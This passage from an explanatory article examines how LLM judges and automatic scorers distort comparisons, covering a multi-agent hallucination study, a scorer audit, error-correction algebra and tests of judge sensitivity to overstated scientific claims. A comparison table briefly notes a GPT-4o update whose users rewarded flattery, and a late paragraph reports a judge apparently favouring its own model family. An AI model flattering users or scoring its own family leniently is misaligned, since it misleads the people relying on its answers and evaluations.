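A scorer can be right about most answers and still give a misleading comparison. Studies of false statements often compare how frequently language models make them under different conditions, such as with and without pressure from a user. If the scorer makes more mistakes in one condition, some of the measured difference will come from those mistakes. Two papers from 2026 describe examples, one involving an LLM judge whose repeated judgments agreed well and the other an automatic scorer that looked very accurate.

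### Agents that reported each other's mistakes

Rodrigues (2026) originally claimed in *Hallucination as Context Drift* that letting AI agents read one another's messages spread hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true). A later version of the paper withdraws the claim.

In the experiment, three agents planned a trip. One wrote the itinerary, one booked flights and hotels, and one advised on matters such as weather and food. Rodrigues deliberately gave them faulty information. The booking agent had the airport of a different city, the adviser had the weather for the wrong month, and the itinerary agent was missing the last two days of the trip. In one condition, the agents exchanged only the messages they needed for the task. In the other, each agent broadcast everything it knew at every step.

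The first version of the paper reported a hallucination rate of 49.2% without broadcasting and 65.8% with it. Rodrigues attributed the increase to the booking agent's wrong city reaching the other two agents, which then adopted it. Rodrigues checked only the judge's reliability, by running it twice on 20 outputs. The two sets of verdicts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79.

The judge checked whether each output contradicted a known fact about the trip. Suppose the trip is to Barcelona, and the planner points out that the booking agent has found flights to Lisbon by mistake. The planner is right, but its message contains a wrong destination, so the judge could count it as a hallucination. Agents that receive all of their teammates' messages have more mistakes to report, so broadcasting could raise the hallucination score even if no agent treated a false claim as true.

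Rodrigues could not re-score the outputs from the first version, but did re-score those from a revised experiment, which had 25 trials without broadcasting and 10 with it. Three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, labeled how each output treated six facts about the trip, and the majority label was used. An error was "asserted" if the output stated the wrong value as its own view or planned around it. It was "attributed" if the wrong value appeared only as something another source had said, or as one side of an open question. An output that did both was labeled as asserting the error.

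The table gives the effect of broadcasting on the share of facts that count as errors, so +0.10 would mean an increase of 10 percentage points.

| What counts as an error | Effect of broadcasting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction, according to the original judge | +0.2650 | 0.2246 to 0.3054 |
| Any mention of a wrong value (asserted or attributed) | +0.1996 | 0.1522 to 0.2470 |
| Attributed errors only | +0.2204 | 0.1531 to 0.2877 |
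| Asserted errors only | −0.0208 | −0.0458 to 0.0041 |

When mentions counted as errors, the new judges found about three quarters of the original effect, and the remaining 0.065 comes from their other disagreements with the original judge. When only assertions counted, the increase disappeared. Rodrigues also examined 50 outputs from agents that had received the wrong destination from the booking agent. In 49 of them, the agent attributed it to another source, and by majority vote, the judges found none that asserted it.

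An attributed error does not mean that the agent got the fact right, because the label also covers agents that could not decide between two values. Such an agent has not hallucinated, but it may not produce a usable plan. In the first version of the paper, an LLM judge's ratings of the final itineraries' consistency fell from 0.342 to 0.229 with broadcasting. Broadcasting may therefore have done some harm, but of a different kind from what Rodrigues first described.

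Rodrigues tested whether the new judges could detect assertions by using teams that had received no faulty information. These teams asserted 0.5% of the facts wrongly, compared with 12.5% for the misinformed teams that did not broadcast, so the asserted score does respond to errors. But in this test the agents' own instructions contained the wrong values, so the result doesn't show that the judges would detect an agent adopting a teammate's mistake.

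Philosophers call this the distinction between use and mention, and language models had already failed to make it in content moderation. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, gave language models posts that rebutted misinformation, many of which repeated the false claim to reject it. GPT-4, the best model they tested, classified 10.21% of these rebuttals as misinformation. Across rebuttals of misinformation and of hate speech, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the posts where it had also confused mention with use, and 4.5% of the others. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors.

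### Mixed results in later trials

In November 2026, Rodrigues ran 40 new trials in each condition and had two Claude models judge the outputs. The main analysis counted an error as asserted only if both judges classified it that way. Under that rule, broadcasting lowered the asserted rate by 0.0505. When one judge's verdict was enough, broadcasting raised it by 0.0161, with an interval from 0.0024 to 0.0299. Rodrigues had committed in advance to accepting the less favourable result if the two rules disagreed, so the paper does not claim that the new trials showed no increase.

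The results therefore don't settle whether broadcasting makes agents assert slightly more or slightly fewer errors. But even the less favourable figure is only about 6% of the original +0.265. Mentions of wrong values rose under both rules, by 0.0557 and 0.1542.

The prompts had asked agents to flag conflicts, which may have led them to report more of other agents' errors. Rodrigues removed those requests in further trials, and broadcasting still raised mentions, by 0.1161 when both judges had to agree and by 0.2016 when one was enough.

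When a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, was used for all three agents, the two criteria led to opposite conclusions. In 16 trials per condition, broadcasting reduced the asserted rate from 15.6% to 1.8%, according to an Opus 5.5 judge, but the share of facts with any mention of a wrong value rose from 34.5% to 57.3%. A developer who counted mentions as hallucinations would have rejected broadcasting, even though agents asserted far fewer errors with it. Counting mentions also favours agents that keep quiet about their teammates' mistakes.

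No person has yet labelled any of these outputs for whether it asserts or attributes an error. Rodrigues plans a human check of 120 of them. The three judges in the re-scoring agreed with a kappa of 0.763, but they might all tend to excuse certain kinds of assertion. In the November trials, every judge and every agent was a Claude model.

### A scorer with a high F1

Ancil Crayton's *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* examines a comparison between prompts. Six language models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Follow-up prompts then asked them to reconsider or pressed them for an answer, for example by insisting that the film was real. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made an unsupported claim about the invented city, film or scientist. It used fixed rules for most responses and sent the ambiguous ones to an LLM judge.

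Crayton checked the scorer on 288 responses, 48 for each of six prompts. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3. The scorer correctly flagged 120 responses, wrongly flagged 18, missed 4 and correctly passed 146.

Researchers often summarise such results with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged responses that deserved it, here 120 / 138, or 0.870. Recall is the share of the responses that deserved a flag and got one, here 120 / 124, or 0.968. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

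F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.916

Many researchers would accept a scorer with this F1. The table breaks the result down by prompt, using Crayton's names. The false-positive rate is the share of responses with no unsupported claims that were flagged by the scorer. The signed error is the scorer's count of unsupported claims minus the reference count, as a percentage of the 48 responses.

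| Prompt | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Correctly passed | False-positive rate | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 27 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 33.3% | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 7 | 1 | 3 | 37 | 2.6% | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 23 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 4.0% | +2.1 |
| Existence | 15 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 9.4% | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 20 | 5 | 0 | 23 | 17.9% | +10.4 |
| Authority | 28 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 5.0% | +2.1 |

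The false-positive rates range from 2.6% (1 of 38) to 33.3% (7 of 21), but they are based on very few cases. A statistical test did not rule out that the true rates were the same for all six prompts (p = 0.105). The table shows that a scorer can have a high F1 and still have very uneven error counts, but it can't establish which prompts make scoring errors more likely.

F1 also depends on which responses one checks. The same scorer's F1 was only 0.669 on a separate set of 550 responses, which Crayton had deliberately filled with difficult cases.

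### The same questions under different prompts

The stronger evidence comes from a second audit, in which Crayton examined the responses to four follow-up prompts for each of 300 combinations of model and question. The neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider. The certainty prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The confidence prompt also stated that the thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging. The last prompt told the model to assume the thing existed and answer directly. Two language models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, each labelled all 1,200 responses.

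The table gives the difference in the rate of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral Large 3 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus "assume it exists" | −16.3 | −16.7 | −19.0 |

When measured with the scorer, telling a model that it probably knows the answer increased invention by 9.3 points. With Mistral's labels, the increase was only 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to +7.8), so there may be no effect. The scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8).

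The evidence that the scorer exaggerated the effect of the confidence prompt is weaker. The scorer's estimate of the effect was 4.3 points too high by Mistral's labels but only 0.6 points too high by MiniMax's.

The scorer and Mistral gave almost the same result for the last comparison, but better scoring wouldn't fix its other problem, which is that the model is given a different task in each prompt. A model told to assume a film exists is following instructions when it describes the plot, so its unsupported claims are not the same kind of failure as those it makes after a neutral prompt.

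All of these corrections use language models' ratings as the reference. The two raters disagreed on only 4.75% of the 1,200 responses and gave the same 2.3-point estimate for the certainty prompt. But if that prompt led to subtler inventions that both raters tended to miss, the scorer's 9.3-point estimate might be closer to the truth. Changing seven of Mistral's 600 labels for that comparison could also reduce the 2.3-point estimate to zero. Crayton collected no human labels, so the audit shows that the scorer disagreed with two other language models but does not establish the true rate of unsupported claims.

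### The error in a comparison

Both cases follow from a short piece of algebra. Let p be the true rate of false statements in one condition. Let α be the scorer's false-positive rate there, and β its false-negative rate, the share of false statements it misses. The scorer flags the false statements it doesn't miss, plus some of the responses that contain none:

scored rate = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

Subtracting the true rate p gives the signed error:

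signed error = (1 − p)α − pβ

False positives push it up and false negatives push it down. Because the scored rate in each condition is the true rate plus the signed error, subtracting one condition from the other gives:

scored difference − true difference = signed error in condition A − signed error in condition B

An error of the same size in both conditions cancels out, however large it is. If the two errors differ, the measured difference between the conditions is off by that amount.

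The signed error is the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, divided by the number of responses. In Crayton's audit of 288 responses, it was (5 − 0) / 48, or +10.4 points, for the confidence prompt and (1 − 0) / 48, or +2.1 points, for the neutral prompt. The scorer should therefore overstate the difference between the two prompts by 8.3 points.

On these responses, the scorer got the direction of the difference between the two prompts wrong, despite its F1 of 0.916. It flagged 25 of the 48 responses to the confidence prompt and 24 of the 48 to the neutral one, a difference of +2.1 percentage points. According to the reference labels, the correct counts were 20 and 23, a difference of −6.3 points.

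Forty-eight responses per prompt are too few to determine which prompt leads to more unsupported claims. In the larger matched audit, the confidence prompt led to more. The scorer's rates were 51.0% for the confidence prompt and 39.7% for the neutral one, while Mistral's were 47.0% and 40.0%. The scorer's signed errors were therefore +4.0 and −0.3 points, so it overstated the difference between the prompts by 4.3 points.

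The same calculation works for Rodrigues's re-scored experiment if asserted errors are the truth that the original judge was supposed to measure.

| | Without broadcasting | With broadcasting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge's rate | 0.2892 | 0.5542 | +0.2650 |
| Asserted errors | 0.1250 | 0.1042 | −0.0208 |
| Signed error | 0.1642 | 0.4500 | +0.2858 |

The judge overcounted in both conditions, but by nearly three times as much with broadcasting. Broadcasting caused this difference by giving the agents more errors to talk about, which gave the judge more opportunities to make its usual mistake. A change that researchers want to study can easily affect the scorer as well as the behaviour, and the score then combines both effects.

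### Equal error rates

Even when the scorer's error rates are the same in both conditions, the signed errors can differ, because they also depend on p, the true rate of false statements. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 10% of sound responses and misses 20% of false statements in both conditions, and the true rates are 20% and 60%. The scored rates are then 24% and 52%, so the measured difference is 28 points instead of 40.

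When each error rate is the same in both conditions, the scored difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − α − β, which is 0.7 in this example. The scorer then understates the effect, but it cannot create or reverse one if α + β is less than 1. A false or reversed effect requires at least one error rate to differ between the conditions.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem when they compare groups of patients. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* uses the term "differential misclassification" for cases where the chance of misclassifying people differs between the groups. According to the guidance, when the chance is the same in each group, the error usually makes an effect look smaller.

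### Why a larger sample does not help

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a Spotify paper, Schultzberg (2026) gives an example in which a small difference in error rates reverses a result. A new version of a product gives good answers 65% of the time and the old version 63%, a true improvement of 2 points. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version's style is less familiar. It wrongly approves 5% of each version's bad answers.

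The judge's approval rates are:

- old version: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%
- new version: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%

The improvement of 2 points has become a decline of 0.25 points.

Suppose the team tests each version on 1,000 separate tasks. The 95% interval around the expected result runs from about −4.6 to +4.1 points, so the team would probably conclude that it can't tell which version is better. With a million tasks per version, the interval runs from −0.39 to −0.11 points, and the team would be confident that the new version is worse, although it is better.

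As with a judge's stable preference for one style, more data only makes the mistaken result more precise. According to EFSA's guidance, systematic error "would be present even in an infinitely large study". Using the same tasks for both versions removes some chance variation, but not this error. The team needs trustworthy labels for some answers from each version so that it can estimate the judge's errors for each version separately.

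Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data, using a benchmark's answer key as the reference instead of another language model's opinion. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One LLM judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 points behind, and both 95% intervals for Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's were entirely below zero. The judges underestimated Gemma's accuracy and overestimated Qwen's. This is better evidence than Rodrigues's or Crayton's that such errors can mislead, because there is little doubt about which answers were correct.

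### Correcting the scored rates

If the error rates are known, one can solve the equation for the scored rate to recover the true one:

true rate = (scored rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Crayton applied it to the confidence and neutral prompts, using the error rates from the 288-response audit. The corrected rate is (0.510 − 0.179) / (1 − 0.179), or 40.3%, for the confidence prompt and 37.2% for the neutral prompt. The difference falls from 11.3 points to about 3, compared with 7.0 points using Mistral's labels. But the interval runs from −14.6 to +19.7, because 48 responses per prompt are far too few to estimate the error rates well.

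Estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves money, but it made the result much worse in Fiedler's biology comparison. Gemma's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33.0 with one judge and from 11.5 to 21.8 with the other. The correction divides by 1 − α − β, which is small for a poor judge, so it magnifies any mismatch between the assumed error rates and the real ones.

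Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left intervals about 100 points wide. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which takes the average of each model's reference labels and refines it using the judge's scores. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

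## A judge that ignored changes of style and missed changes of meaning

Another way to find a judge's errors is to edit a text and see whether the verdict changes. Most tests of this kind use edits that shouldn't matter, such as adding bold text, and count any change of verdict as an error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must also change its verdict when an edit changes the quality it is meant to judge. They tested seven LLM judges with both kinds of edit. The judges nearly always ignored changes of style, but they also missed about two thirds of the changes of meaning.

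### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues call the two rates invariance (S) and sensitivity (R):

S = P(verdict stays the same, when the edit leaves the construct unchanged)

R = P(verdict changes, when the edit alters the construct)

Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the criterion. Making an answer more formal should not affect a verdict on its accuracy, but it could well affect a verdict on its tone. The size of the edit doesn't matter, since changing one word, from "some" to "all", can make a true statement false. Rodrigues's original judge lacked sensitivity in this sense, because it gave the same verdict whether an answer asserted an error or only reported one.

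A judge that calls every text acceptable never changes its verdict after an edit, so S = 1 and R = 0. It would pass any test that checks only whether irrelevant edits affect the verdict, and it would give the same verdicts on every rerun. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

The average of S and R is 0.5 for both of these useless judges, but the harmonic mean is 0 for both and 1 for a perfect judge. Chen and colleagues' claim that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one is therefore too strong. There is still good reason to report the two rates separately, because false alarms and missed errors can do very different amounts of harm.

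R also includes changes of verdict in either direction, so a judge that rated a claim more favorably after someone exaggerated it would count as sensitive.

### What the constant judge proves

Chen and colleagues offer a proof that S and R are independent, meaning that any combination of the two is possible. They imagine a judge that keeps its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and changes it with probability r after an edit that alters the construct, where s and r can be set to any values. But a real judge receives only the text, without being told how it was edited. To behave like the judge in the proof, it would have to recognise which edits alter the construct, which is the ability R is supposed to measure.

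The main conclusion doesn't depend on this proof. A perfect judge has S = 1 and R = 1, but the constant judge has S = 1 and R = 0, so perfect invariance is compatible with no sensitivity at all. R can also fall between 0 and 1 when S = 1. A judge that uses only the text, assesses physics claims perfectly and calls every other claim acceptable has S = 1, and if a third of the construct-altering edits are to physics claims, it has R = 1/3.

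So even a perfect result on a test of invariance can't show that a judge is sensitive. For example, Norman and colleagues reported tiny verbosity correlations for 21 judges, but those correlations don't show whether the judges notice errors. The constant judge doesn't show whether the judges people actually use are insensitive, so that has to be tested empirically.

Chen and colleagues also infer from their proof that common ways of making judges more reliable, such as taking the majority of several verdicts, have "no predicted effect" on sensitivity. This doesn't follow, because two quantities can take any combination of values and still tend to move together. If a judge gives exaggerated claims slightly lower grades but its grades also vary at random, averaging several grades would make the difference easier to detect. Chen and colleagues planned to test majority votes and panels of judges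 but had not yet done so.

### Comparing judges at equal invariance

A judge can score as more sensitive just by changing its verdict more often. A judge that changes its verdict at random after 90% of edits, regardless of meaning, has R = 0.9, and one that does so after 10% of edits has R = 0.1. The first appears nine times as sensitive, although neither responds to meaning. Any such judge has R = 1 − S, so R is evidence that a judge responds to meaning only if it is greater than 1 − S.

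*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) measured both rates for judges of text two years before Chen and colleagues, who believed they were the first to do so. Its results show why the comparison must be made at equal invariance. GPT-4 Turbo scored answers before and after edits. Some edits introduced errors, while others, such as paraphrases, should not have changed the score.

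With a plain prompt that asked for an explanation and a score, GPT-4 Turbo's score changed after 46% of the factual errors, compared with 24% with a detailed rubric. Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that the model did better with the simpler prompts. But with the plain prompt, the score also changed after 29% of the harmless edits, compared with 3% with the rubric. The gap between these rates was 17 percentage points for the plain prompt and 21 for the rubric, so the rubric was probably no worse at separating errors from harmless edits. The rubric used a three-point scale, which would make score changes less common after both errors and harmless edits.

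Newer judges can also raise fewer false alarms but miss more real faults. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges had a record to check documents against, and they missed faults that the record left out. Presenting the record as less trustworthy or as incomplete led three of the four judges to catch most of the faults they had missed, but their false alarms on harmless decoys also returned.

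To deal with this, Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade and used their own cut-off to turn the grades into verdicts. A stricter cut-off means fewer changes of verdict, so S rises and R falls. They compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

### Claims edited to overstate their evidence

The experiment's construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A language model edited well-supported sentences from four domains, either to overstate the evidence or to change only the style. A model from a second family checked that the edits kept the facts the same and the length similar. The judges came from neither family.

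Three people then compared each original with its edited version, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either one claimed more than the evidence supported. An edit stayed in the test only if at least two of them gave the intended answer. This left 246 of the 288 overstatements and 96 of the 190 changes of style. In an earlier version of the procedure, a language model made this decision, and it rejected all 12 edits that made a claim sound more certain. That version of the test would therefore have left out the edits that language models most often miss.

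At the chosen cut-offs, the seven judges changed their verdicts after an average of 5.5% of the harmless edits (average S = 0.945) and 31.9% of the overstatements (average R = 0.319). They did respond to meaning, but much less than they should have. The table gives the results for each type of edit.

| Edit | Kind | Number of edits | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 31 | 44.5% |
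| Extend the claim to a related domain | Scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Present one observation as a general truth | Scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 34 | 29.9% |
| Remove a condition | Strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 49 | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | Strength | 48 | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | Style | 22 | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | Style | 54 | 5.3% |
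| Change the formatting | Style | 20 | 2.9% |

Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku was also the least repeatable judge. When it regraded a sentence, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite always gave the same grade, and its sensitivity was 0.408. A developer choosing between these two for repeatability would have picked the less sensitive one.

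The judges' invariance, S, varied from 0.906 to 0.979 because some judges used so few different grades that no cut-off gave an S close to 0.90. Llama 4 Scout's low sensitivity may therefore come partly from its stricter setting, which had an S of 0.979. Nemotron 3 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash can be compared more directly because both had an S of 0.906. Nemotron's sensitivity was 0.447 and DeepSeek's was 0.245.

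All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. A judge may also lower its grade for an overstated claim without changing its verdict, so a low R doesn't prove that the judge missed the edit.

The invariance figure also leaves out edits that make sentences longer. Chen and colleagues had meant to include two types, but the language model kept padding the sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. After a filter removed most of these phrases, the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. Chen and colleagues dropped both types, so the S of 0.945 doesn't measure verbosity bias.

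### Wider claims and stronger claims

Suppose a study supports the claim that a drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis. Dropping "with arthritis" widens the claim's scope to all adults. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" strengthens the claim's commitment, because it no longer allows for doubt.

The judges changed their verdicts after 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits, a difference of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges changed their verdicts more often after scope edits, though Llama 4 Scout's difference was only 0.3 points. Before taking measurements, Chen and colleagues predicted a difference of 33 points and committed to treating anything below 10 points as a refutation. The result narrowly passed this test, but the interval includes values that would have failed it.

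Changes in sentence length are unlikely to explain the difference. Both kinds of edit changed length by a median of about 5%. Scope edits tended to lengthen sentences and strength edits to shorten them, and the judges graded longer sentences slightly better. That preference would make the judges less likely to mark down scope edits, which would shrink the observed difference, so Chen and colleagues call 0.121 a lower bound.

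But they didn't control for the size of the exaggeration. Changing "some" to "all" may exaggerate more than removing "may" does, and the annotators recorded which sentence exaggerated but not by how much. A judge that reacted only to the size of an exaggeration could produce the same pattern.

The boundary between the two kinds is also debatable. Removing a condition counts as a strength edit, but dropping "when taken with food" from "the drug reduces pain when taken with food" also makes the claim cover more situations. The judges noticed these edits about as often as scope edits, and moving them to the scope group raises the difference to about 0.16. This regrouping was made after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it suggests that the edits judges miss are mostly removed hedges and added intensifiers.

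*RIGOURATE* (2026) found that overstated claims contain more words expressing probability, such as "guaranteed", and extent, such as "completely". Chen and colleagues equate extent with scope and regard this finding as the strongest outside support for their distinction. But "completely" seems to intensify a claim rather than widen the population it covers, so the support is weak.

Their abstract also states that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength. This would explain an earlier finding by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee that such requests made models overgeneralise more. However, Chen and colleagues have not measured these effects, and the body of their paper gives only predicted figures.

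### Labels that surface features can predict

Chen and colleagues argue that judges can miss so much and still agree well with the labels used to check them because those labels can be partly predicted without understanding the texts. They trained simple predictors to guess which of two answers the label favoured from features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. The predictors were right 67.4% of the time on MT-Bench's human votes, 62.4% on both RewardBench and its successor, and 54.7% on RM-Bench. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe their result as 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and has no such figure.

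They also argue that the problem appears only when the predictor sees both answers, as a judge would, but they base this on comparing a chance-corrected coefficient for single answers with raw accuracy for pairs. When both are corrected for chance, RewardBench's labels are slightly easier to predict from single answers (0.303) than from pairs (0.249), and MT-Bench's are only slightly harder (0.300 from single answers and 0.348 from pairs).

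A small calculation shows how predictable labels can hide a judge's insensitivity. Suppose a judge can really tell which answer is better on 55% of MT-Bench pairs, and on the rest it picks whichever answer the surface predictor would. If the predictor is equally accurate on both groups of pairs, the judge agrees with the labels on this share of them:

0.55 + (0.45 × 0.674) ≈ 0.85

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports the same figure, 85%, for GPT-4's agreement with people when ties are left out. That figure alone doesn't show whether GPT-4 works like the judge in the example. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes a similar point about a dataset in which the preferred answer is longer in 58% of pairs. A model that favours length will look more accurate on that dataset.

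Still, 85% is well above 67.4%, so GPT-4's verdicts must reflect something that the simple predictors missed. People agreed with one another 81% of the time, about 14 points above the surface predictor. Agreement with the labels becomes uninformative only when that gap closes. It nearly closed on a dataset that some members of Chen's team had helped build, where the labels recorded how each text had been produced and the predictors were right on 99.6% of pairs.

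Even when nobody could predict the labels from surface features, a judge's overall agreement with them may not reveal a specific weakness. If the correct choice depends on a missing hedge in only 5 of 100 pairs, a judge that guesses on those five will lose only two or three percentage points of agreement.

### A length control that reversed the cue

Chen and colleagues cite RewardBench as a failed attempt to remove a length cue. They say its makers required the preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one, so that a judge could not succeed by favouring length. In the published set, the preferred answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs, so the control replaced the cue with its opposite, and always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

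The general warning is sound, but this account of RewardBench is doubtful. Under a rule that applied to every pair, no preferred answer would have been longer than the rejected one. The two percentages also add up to 100, so either no pair had answers of equal length or the calculation counted ties in favor of the shorter-answer rule. Ties are plausible because about a third of the pairs compare correct code with faulty code. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report in *RewardBench* that the two versions often differ by only one or two tokens.

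The choice of material may explain the cue better. In 490 of the 2,985 pairs, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful text, which will usually be longer. A predictor that uses short strings of characters could also identify refusals from words such as "sorry". This would count as relying on surface form, even though refusing was the right response.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) had the labels that were hardest to predict. It presents each correct and each incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs, in which neither length nor formatting consistently marks the right answer.

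One of their examples shows poor invariance and poor sensitivity together. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the statement wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding another clause to the wrong statement raised its score to 4.66, above the correct statement's score.

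### Do the results carry over to other constructs?

Sensitivity probably varies a lot between constructs. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that, with the detailed rubric, GPT-4 Turbo's scores stayed the same after 97% of harmless edits. The scores changed after 63% of reasoning errors, 24% of factual errors, 23% of failures to follow instructions and 14% of flaws in long-form writing. An average sensitivity of 0.319 to overstated claims is therefore a poor estimate of how often the same judges would notice a wrong calculation.

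Overstated science may also be unusually hard for language models to judge. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions and generics (unqualified general statements) higher than both laypeople and experts did. Some of the models' readings may have been reasonable, but a judge that readily accepts such statements will be less likely to penalise them.

Other constructs can have the same problem. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, pairs of health answers in which one met a criterion and the other violated it. The model's verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. They then kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion, which Chen and colleagues had not tried. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another.

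A judge that gives the same verdict on opposite questions can't be answering the question it was asked. But another small model wrote the contrasting answers and the reversed criteria, and Bagaria and colleagues checked them less thoroughly than Chen and colleagues checked their own edits. Some pairs may not have been true opposites, which would make the judge look worse than it was. Bagaria and colleagues also didn't test harmless edits, so there is no measure of invariance to compare the figures with.

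Chen and colleagues' method works only if people agree that a small edit has changed the construct. People can agree on this for a wrong number or a missing hedge. Agreement would be much harder for helpfulness, because an extra paragraph may help one reader and annoy another.

Their judges also graded single sentences, but a judge of a chatbot's answers may have to notice one missing hedge in several paragraphs. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) tests how a judge's response to the same small change of meaning depends on where the change occurs and what text surrounds it.

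## How to find which part of an evaluation is mismatched

The eight cases went wrong in different places, and a check that exposed one fault would often have missed another. The table compares them.

| Case | Evaluator | Criterion | Claim | What was reliable | What went wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | Which answer is preferable? | One model is better than another | Repeated verdicts | The judge favoured long answers | Prompting one model for short and long answers |
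| Audit of 21 judges | LLM judges | Which answer is better? | A consistent judge is a good one | Repeated verdicts | Some verdicts depended on the order of the answers | Swapping the answers |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | Which answer do you like better? | The top model is the most capable | Scores from many votes | Style affected the votes, and liking is not ability | Regression on style; comparison with benchmarks |
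| Customer service | Outside readers | How did it feel to be served? | The agent did its job | Agreement between readers | Readers could not see whether the task had succeeded | Database records and the base rate of failure |
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | Thumbs up or down | The new model serves users better | Several signs of approval pointed the same way | Users liked flattery | Behaviour after release |
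| Raters short of time | Paid readers and programmers | Is the answer correct? | Training made answers more accurate | Programmers agreed fairly well | Raters could not check the answers | Reference answers and full test sets |
| False statements (two studies) | An LLM judge; an automatic scorer | Does the output contain a false or unsupported statement? | One condition causes more false statements | Repeated verdicts, in one study | Scoring errors differed between conditions | Measuring the errors in each condition |
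| Edited scientific claims | Small LLM judges | Does the claim go beyond its evidence? | A judge that ignores style is valid | Verdicts after changes of style | Judges missed most changes of meaning | Edits that changed only the meaning |

Most mismatches come from four faults, which need different repairs. One is an evaluator's irrelevant preference, such as GPT-4's for long answers. Researchers can hold that feature constant or adjust for it. Another is an unsuitable evaluator, like the readers who had three minutes for a long passage. In that case, someone with more knowledge, time or evidence has to do the scoring.

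A better evaluator doesn't help when the question is wrong. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, the corrected version of the trip-planning study, Rodrigues (2026) found that three capable judges still reproduced most of the false effect when every mention of an error counted. If the claim is broader than the evidence, the scores may not need repair. Arena's votes are decent evidence of what its visitors like, but anyone using them to make a claim about ability needs to find other evidence or narrow the claim.

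One evaluation can have several faults. Arena's voters respond to style, often can't check facts, and report what they like, whereas people want to know what a model can do. Style control addresses only the first fault. In the customer-service study, the outside readers couldn't see the agent's actions, and their instructions asked about feelings. The supervisor judge had neither problem, but it may have had an irrelevant preference. Bodhwani and colleagues compared supervisor ratings from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The gap between the two judges' ratings was 0.75 points larger, on a 7-point scale, for agents built on Claude than for other agents. They attribute this to Claude favouring its own family, though the same gap would appear if GPT-5.5 rated Claude-based agents unusually harshly.

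### Kane's chain from performance to decision

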